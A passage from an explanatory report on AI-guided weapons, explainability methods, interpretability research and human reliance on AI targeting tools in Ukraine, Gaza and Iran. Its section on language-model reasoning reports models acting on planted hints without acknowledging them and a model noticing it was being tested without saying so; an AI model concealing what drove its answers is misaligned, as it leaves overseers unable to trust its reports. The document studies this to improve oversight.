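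The success figures also give little indication of how often a recogniser working alone would pick the wrong vehicle. In the systems CSIS describes, the pilot usually picks the target and the software steers the last stretch, and a hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

Strikes are also difficult to confirm. A manufacturer who had delivered more than 10,000 units of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation. The manufacturer was certain of strikes on three tanks and many logistics targets. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by intermediate-range drones, many of them with AI guidance. This count is better documented, but a success rate cannot be calculated without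 the number of launches.

Pilots are confident that the guidance helps against jamming. One told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without it. This is plausible, because a portable jammer protects only a few hundred metres and the drone can lock on from further away. How much of the gain comes from defeating jamming is unknown. CSIS also blames misses on pilot error, signal delay, fast-moving targets and hills that block radio, and the software helps with all of these. Separating the effects would take trials of drones with and without the software, both with and without jamming. The closest test in the CSIS study took place on a range in 2024, when a V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft, made by the American company Shield AI, flew successfully against seven powerful jammers.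 That test showed the aircraft could keep operating, but it did not test whether a weapon would hit.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable, so they have no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Better guidance does not get a drone past air defences, however. The British defence institute RUSI estimated that less than 10% of the munitions in Ukraine's long-range strikes had reached a target (reported in Euromaidan Press, 2025).

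### Human error and learning through use

Defenders of these weapons can fairly reply that people are also deceived. Inflatable tanks fool pilots, and if CSIS's figures are roughly right, a tired operator with a failing video link misses far more often than the software. A fair test would compare the weapon with the crew it would replace, in the same weather and against the same decoys. But a lower miss rate would not show how often each attacks the wrong target, and one error in shared software can affect many drones at once.

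The other reply is that fielded systems improve quickly. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and the drone performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. After more than 30 visits to the country, Skydio's engineers produced a successor that resists jamming and navigates without GPS. CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and that developers favour small models partly because they are quick to retrain. Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, argues that AI guidance has largely solved a jamming problem that once looked likely to end Ukraine's drone campaign.

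Opponents improve as well. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes AI-enhanced weapons among the Russian drones that were shot down and examined by investigators. Even against weapons without AI, countermeasures that work one year may fail the next. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming.

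Learning from use also requires someone to notice the mistakes. US regulators require companies to report crashes on public roads while a car's autonomy is engaged. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) used those reports to sort crashes in San Francisco into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by others. A one-way drone, by contrast, destroys its camera and computer when it hits. If the pilot never received its last video frames, a strike on a farmer's lorry may be recorded as a strike on an army lorry, and the next round of training will then teach the network to repeat the error.

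## Explainability: what explanations of AI outputs show

Engineers who learn of a mistaken strike will want to know what caused it. Suppose a drone attacks anything that its recognition model scores above 0.9 as a missile launcher, and the model gives 0.92 to a lorry carrying drainage pipes, parked beside an army truck. An "explanation" of that score could mean four things: a model simple enough to read directly, a highlight of the parts of the picture that affected the score, a statement of what change would have altered the score, or an account of the mechanism inside the model.

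### Four explanations of one score

A readable model might add up points for features of the vehicle, using the formula z = −4 + 3t + 2a + 1.5m. Here t is 1 if the vehicle carries long tubes, a is 1 if it has at least four axles, and m is 1 if a military vehicle stands next to it. Otherwise each is 0. The lorry has all three features, so z is 2.5, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts to a score of 0.92. No separate explanation is needed, because readers can see from the model itself how much each feature added to z.

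A neural network that works from pixels has no such list of features. Engineers can instead produce a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affected the score. For the lorry, it might colour the pipes and part of the army truck. The map shows which pixels mattered, but not why. The network may have learned what launch tubes look like, or it may respond to any set of parallel lines.

A counterfactual explanation would be that without the army truck the score would have been 0.73, so the drone would not have attacked. In the readable model, engineers can work this out by subtracting the truck's 1.5 from z. With a network, they have to edit the picture and run the network again. Many edits would bring the score below 0.9, and the smallest are often the invisible pixel changes that an attacker would use, so engineers have to limit the search to changes that could happen in the real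 world.

A mechanistic explanation traces the network's calculation step by step. Engineers might find one unit that responds to parallel cylinders, another that responds to rows of wheels, and a later unit that combines the two. They could then predict that the network will also misread a lorry loaded with logs.

| Explanation | What a designer learns | What an operator learns | What an investigator learns |
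|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Which features carry too much weight | Which features to check against the video | How the score came about, step by step |
| Saliency map | Where to look for a misleading cue | Whether the model responded to the vehicle or its surroundings | Where the evidence lay, but not how the model read it |
| Counterfactual | Which cue to vary in the next training images | What would have to be wrong for the attack to be a mistake | Whether one feature made the difference |
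| Mechanism | Which other objects will cause the same error | Little that is usable in a few seconds | Whether the fault was general or peculiar to this picture |

The investigator's column assumes traceability, since nobody can rerun the calculation without the original picture and the exact software.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A saliency map that colours only the pipes is plausible, because a person who mistook the lorry for a launcher would probably have done so because of the pipes. But if the army truck pushed the score over 0.9, the map is unfaithful, and an operator who relies on it will not think to question the truck. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets the standard that a saliency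 map should identify every region that substantially influenced the output, and no others.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, usually by changing the model or the input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme on explainable AI. *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by West Point professor Scott Sullivan, quotes its stated aim of enabling soldiers to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. DARPA pursued three strategies: training neural networks to learn features that people can recognise, building models with a more readable structure, and fitting a simple model to the inputs and outputs of an opaque one. The programme ended in 2021. In a retrospective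 that year, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, some of whom had managed the programme, concluded that there was no universal solution because different users need different explanations.

### Saliency maps under test

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel according to the gradient of the score. If S is the score for "missile launcher" and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the gradient ∂S/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Guided backpropagation refines this by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. A pixel that mattered a great deal can have a gradient near zero once the score has levelled off, so integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

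Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. The gradient map did change, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, a method that works from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps throughout.

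In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of their training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

With integrated gradients, the sign of each value shows whether a pixel counted for or against the label. In the first test, these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had lost their training. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any model or training data, and found some of them very similar. A clear outline of the pipes on the lorry could therefore show little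 more than the edges in the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the task, so failing it is not always conclusive. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Passing is not conclusive either, because a map can change with the weights and still omit something important.

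Removal tests measure that more directly. Researchers delete the highlighted parts first and see how quickly the model's performance falls, then repeat the test starting with the parts the map rates least important. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) did this with images divided into 196 patches. It scored each method by the area under the second performance curve minus the area under the first, so a random ranking would score about 0. On a standard set of photographs, four methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38, which shows that the maps carry information about the model and that some carry more than others.

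Blacking out patches creates another problem. The model may do worse because a picture full of black squares is unlike anything in its training data, not because the missing patches mattered. An earlier benchmark described in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* avoided this by retraining the model on the altered pictures, and several methods then did little better than a random ranking. The same review cites experiments in which imperceptible changes to a picture altered the map, so an opponent could mislead the person checking a weapon's output as well as the weapon itself.

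Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, report in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that the explainability of object detectors, including those for target recognition, depends heavily on the model, its training data and where it operates. Explainability often gets worse when the data shift. If they are right, a saliency map that helped on the test range may be least dependable in unfamiliar terrain, where an operator has most reason to consult it.

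### What language models write about their reasoning

Language models can explain their outputs in sentences, and many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An intelligence analyst might ask a model whether a lorry is a launcher and get the answer that it is, because it has launch tubes and four axles. But the model may have relied on something its explanation left out, such as a colleague's note earlier in the same file that called the vehicle a "suspected launcher".

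Researchers test for this by planting such hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a second AI model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

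The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's hint and only 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is discouraging for the analyst, because a colleague's opinion in a file is more like the professor's hint than the stolen key.

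These percentages are rough. A different judging procedure gave an overall figure of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints. Chance also affects the results, because a model's explanations can vary between runs just as its answers can, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If a model happened to switch to the hinted answer for unrelated reasons, Young's test would count the switch against faithfulness even though the model had nothing to acknowledge.

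Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the cause may simply be that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. In either case, an investigator would need the armed force to have kept the full chain of thought.

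*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models, acting as observers, then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

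The score is the share of the possible improvement in observers' accuracy that the explanation delivers: (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error and scores 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones, which is evidence that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack.

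But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run over four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and gave as its reason a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer into the men.

The two studies are compatible because an explanation can convey most of what a model generally relies on and still omit the decisive factor in a particular answer. Such explanations can help designers looking for general tendencies, but they are less useful to an investigator trying to establish why one strike happened.

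Some of the missing information exists inside the model before it writes anything. A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal values. Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that probes applied before the first word of reasoning matched a monitor that read the whole chain of thought at predicting whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

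### Interpretability in 2026

The case for examining models' internal computations has grown stronger as models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

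Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that solve immediate problems.

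*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical method for translating a model's internal values into English. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns internal values into a written description, and the other tries to recover the values from the description alone. The closer the recovered values are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

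The training rewards only accurate recovery, so a description could contain invented details as long as the second copy can decode it. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Other researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting networks directly. Many of a network's units, called neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was superposition, which holds that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If that is true, researchers have to separate the concepts with a second model before they can study the network.

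In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. The same reinterpretation would matter for the drone, where a neuron that responds to both launch tubes and drainage pipes would look mixed to someone who expected a "launcher" neuron. If it in fact detects parallel cylinders, engineers can list the other civilian loads that will activate it.

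Cammarata also retrained the image classifier with newer design features and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative responses were counted separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as "one thing".

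Two groups have since published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Cammarata's company, Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in part of one language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron would respond to from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, did mix unrelated roles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, summarises companion work that found neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time. In Shone and Dunlap's own tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

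Understanding individual neurons is not enough to explain an output. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, to keep the increase in error to no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In one family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 2% to 4% of the neurons needed in the largest model were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit, each token would depend on roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons, and engineers would still have to work out how the others combine.

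In the same news report on Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure concerns the whole computation, whereas Cammarata's 90% concerns its parts. A drone's recogniser is far smaller than these language models, and the results for InceptionV1 suggest that engineers could learn much more about it. But Cammarata's evidence comes from ordinary photographs, and nobody has published a comparable audit of a weapon.

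### Readable models and accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation can never match the original model in every case, because one that did would make the original unnecessary. An explanatory model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. Even when the two models give the same output, they may reach it in different ways.

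Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, a model can be accurate without being complex. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, many models usually fit them about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. In Rudin's best-known example, a rule of a few lines predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used. The rule used age, sex and the number of past offences.

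The usual objection is that readable models work for tables but not for pictures or language. A person's age means something on its own, but the brightness of one pixel does not, and a formula with a term for each of thousands of pixels would be impossible to read and poor at recognising launchers. The Lieber Institute article describes a widespread belief that better-performing models tend to be harder to explain, and suggests that this may have helped make explainability a lower priority for militaries. The objection is persuasive for general language work, because no readable model can summarise a stack of intercepted messages as a large language model can.

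The dispute is closer for images. Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, and that identified birds almost as accurately as ordinary networks. Such a network could show that it matched the lorry's pipes to the tubes of a particular launcher, but not why it treated the two as similar, because an ordinary network still computes the similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead presents an image classifier designed to expose how each patch of the picture contributes to the classification. The maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so they passed the test that guided backpropagation had failed.

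Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is also evidence against a strict trade-off. Design changes meant to help deep networks learn had the side effect of making the last layer legible. The network still isn't readable in Rudin's sense, because it has far too many neurons for anyone to follow a decision by eye.

A readable model can also be kept secret. Armed forces will classify many of their models, and Lindelauf and Meerveld note that companies often keep their methods proprietary to protect a commercial advantage. They suggest that companies could open such systems to trusted government partners under strict contracts. This would help the armed force that buys the weapon but not an outside investigator.

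Designers can also combine the two approaches. One network detects tubes, another counts axles, and a readable formula like the one for the lorry turns their outputs into a score. The detectors remain opaque, but testers can measure each one's error rate separately. The formula ignores anything its designers didn't include, so it may be less accurate than a network that can use the whole picture. But it gives the operator a reason that is easy to check. The display would give "launch tubes" as the main reason for the score, and an operator with a clear picture and enough time could see that the tubes were actually drainage pipes.

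## Whether a weapon needs to be explainable to its users

The argument for requiring explanations has three premises: a commander must judge whether each attack is justified, that judgement requires reasons, and an opaque system recommends targets without giving reasons. If all three are true, a commander who attacks because an opaque system recommended it has approved the attack without judging whether it was justified.

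In the Lieber Institute article, Scott Sullivan bases this case on IHL. Soldiers may attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting, for example, but only after an honest assessment of the facts available to them, and they cannot learn from a score of 0.92 what the person did. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because if a system merged expected civilian harm and military advantage into one recommendation, the commander could not see how it had weighed one against the other. Sullivan accepts that AI may often identify targets more accurately than people do, but argues that people cannot apply standards written for human judgement to outputs whose basis they cannot see.

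Some of this opacity has ordinary causes, such as military secrecy and users' lack of technical training. Sullivan is more concerned that a neural network's calculations are so unlike human reasoning that even an expert with full access cannot follow them. Cammarata's results suggest that the gap between the two kinds of reasoning is smaller than it seemed in 2024, at least for image recognisers.

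Lindelauf and Meerveld add that armed forces buy much of their AI from companies that compete on speed and scale, and that armed forces without their own experts cannot tell a finished product from a good presentation. But Lindelauf and Meerveld leave open what level and type of explanation a commander needs and could understand. A commander may have only minutes to consider a model that a ministry's data scientists can study for months.

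An opaque system can still supply reasons. A commander needs evidence that the object is a lawful target, which is different from an explanation of what caused the system's output. Even if nobody understands how a recogniser works, it can draw a box around a vehicle on a screen, and the operator can look at the vehicle.

### Wood's objections

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability is valuable in design but much less so in use. One reason is that most autonomous weapons in service contain no AI. Some anti-tank munitions, for example, respond to ground vibration or engine noise. Users don't need explanations of individual outputs to learn when such weapons work and when they fail.

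Wood's claim has become dated, as the spread of AI-guided drones in Ukraine shows. Wood also argues that opacity can be harmless, as in experimental software that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight, where there is little else to hit by mistake. But how much else there is to hit depends on the airspace. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

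Wood's stronger argument is that nobody is there to read an explanation when an autonomous weapon attacks without supervision. Explanations produced before launch do not solve this problem, because nobody knows in advance the angle, light or temperature in which the weapon will encounter each object. Any list of explanations short enough to use would leave out cases that matter. Explanations therefore mainly help the engineers who train the weapon or investigate its mistakes.

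With such a weapon, the commander has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to launch. The commander still needs to know what the weapon tends to misidentify and where. Engineers can use explanations to learn this and write an instruction, such as not to launch near roads used by lorries carrying pipes. The soldier can then follow the instruction without needing the saliency map behind it.

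A person using a decision-support system, or a weapon that they can stop, could read an explanation in time to act on it, but Wood doubts that it would help much. A brief explanation may omit the factor that misled the system, and a full one may overwhelm a person who has seconds to decide. Explanations can also be uninformative. Wood cites an example from Rudin in which two heat maps of the same photograph looked almost identical, though one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute.

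Wood also worries that explainability could give false assurance. Armed forces might treat it as a formality, or assume that someone trained on one explainable system can safely operate another. Wood would rather give each system a dedicated handler who trains with it. The example is a pet dog, Buddy, who sniffs in six distinguishable ways, one of which means that he has found food and needs to go on the lead at once. A stranger who had read that this sniffing is faster and more frantic would not know what to compare it with.

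The analogy works best when a system behaves consistently and its handler sees it in action many times. A one-way drone flies once, and a software update may change how the next one behaves. A handler can also become familiar with a system's usual behaviour without learning which of its targets were mistakes.

Wood uses the Vincennes to show that poor teamwork between people and machines can be more dangerous than opacity, and quotes an account that blames the crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say nearly the opposite, that the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. If the crew distrusted the system, an explanation might have persuaded them to hold fire, though it might have made an already overconfident crew more overconfident.

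### Proven accuracy in place of reasons

Medical practice challenges the premise that judgement requires reasons. The philosopher Alex London argues that doctors can rightly rely on treatments that nobody can explain, provided that careful trials show they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing but false explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise.

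On this view, preferring explainable systems harms people whenever those systems are less accurate. Suppose an opaque recogniser mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, and a readable recogniser mistakes 5. Among 10,000 civilian vehicles, the opaque recogniser makes 10 errors and the readable one makes 50. If operators would catch none of these errors without explanations, the readable recogniser's explanations have to help them catch 40 of its 50 errors to match the opaque one.

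London's conditions are that developers prove a system's accuracy for one specific task using data from varied settings, compare it with the people or methods it would replace, and keep checking it after release. A case from hospital records shows why the task matters. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct under the usual care, because hospitals typically sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been disastrous. Similarly, a system trained on past strikes might learn which buildings an army tends to attack rather than which buildings are military.

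The hardest condition to meet in war is continued checking of the system's results. Hospitals usually find out whether a patient recovered, but an army that bombs a house may never learn who was inside. If 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and investigators discover only one in five of those errors, the recorded error rate is 2%. The recorded rate falls further if the army counts the people it killed as fighters because the system had rated them as fighters.

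London's argument is therefore much stronger for some military tasks than for others. Testers can drive known tanks, lorries and buses past a vehicle recogniser and count its mistakes. They have no equivalent test for a system that estimates whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, because the answers they would check it against come from intelligence files that may be wrong. When a system's accuracy is unproven, a reviewer's main protection is the chance to examine the evidence behind each rating.

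A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical tool that lacks explanations. Wood sees little point in requiring a weapon to provide explanations when nobody will read them before it attacks. A critic could use the same fact to argue against letting an opaque weapon attack unsupervised.

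### How people respond to advice and explanations

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to AI in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random and came without an explanation.

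Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise AI's limits. The figures are weaker evidence of bias than this interpretation suggests, because they count every change, including those from wrong to right.

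Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

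The cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. London's argument depends on users responding as the cadets did. But the cadets were students identifying drawings with no lives at stake, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, so Kahn and colleagues cannot show that military training caused the difference.

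Experiments have mostly found that adding explanations leads people to accept more of an AI's advice without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

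Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Across the explanation groups, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction did better than the model, compared with 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

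*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Participants who received explanations made better decisions because they accepted more of the system's advice, most of which was correct, not because they caught more of its mistakes.

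Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. They trusted the overall advice more when the two conclusions agreed, even though the researchers had made the system equally accurate in both cases. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Military analysts could make the same mistake if a map and a target list agree only because both rely on the same old file.

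Whether greater acceptance helps depends on how often the system is right. Suppose explanations lead people to accept 10 more recommendations in every 100, regardless of whether they are correct. With the car-price system, 2.5 of those 10 would be wrong. With a detector that searches for rare targets and is wrong in 51% of its detections, about 5 of the 10 would misidentify civilian objects as targets.

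Explanations can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer but not after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. The study appears to have had only about 27 participants, judging by its statistics.

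Results vary with the task. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions, and their own earlier research, in which information about a model's uncertainty helped more than its predictions alone. Mishra and colleagues cite work finding that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can check a claim themselves than on whether they receive an explanation. None of these explanation experiments involved soldiers choosing targets, but they support Wood's concern about false assurance better than they support DARPA's hope that explanations would help soldiers trust AI appropriately.

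### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. Kahn and colleagues describe them as tools for generating targeting recommendations and searching large databases of suspected combatants. According to reports cited in the Lieber Institute article, Israeli officials credited the Gospel with increasing the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, a more than 700-fold rise. The officials' figure does not show how many of the targets were lawful.

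Early press reports alleged that Lavender produced names and that operators then had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders would accept. Israel's assurance that people are involved in selecting targets does not settle the dispute, because a person can be involved and still check very little.

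Explanations would have limited value on either account. An operator with a few seconds has no time to read one. If commanders accepted a high risk of error, explaining each rating would not lower that risk. Suppose civilians make up 5% of the people a system rates above 0.9 and 30% of those it rates between 0.7 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would then put many more civilians on the list, however good the explanations are.

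Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, missing more real targets in order to avoid false ones. Critics of Lavender dispute this assumption in Israel's case. To resolve the dispute, an investigator would need the thresholds, the error rates and the records of who approved each strike, which depend more on traceability than on explanation.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

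The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, though planners work in parallel and may have prepared many targets in advance.

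Maven also reduces the number of people who might question a target. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. O'Connor reports that former officials thought the software had largely worked as programmed in Iran, but that the people using it might be unable to keep up.

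On the first day of the Iran war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

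The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that American investigators had found the United States responsible for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the United States never targets civilians and that the investigation was continuing. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to say whether AI had played a role.

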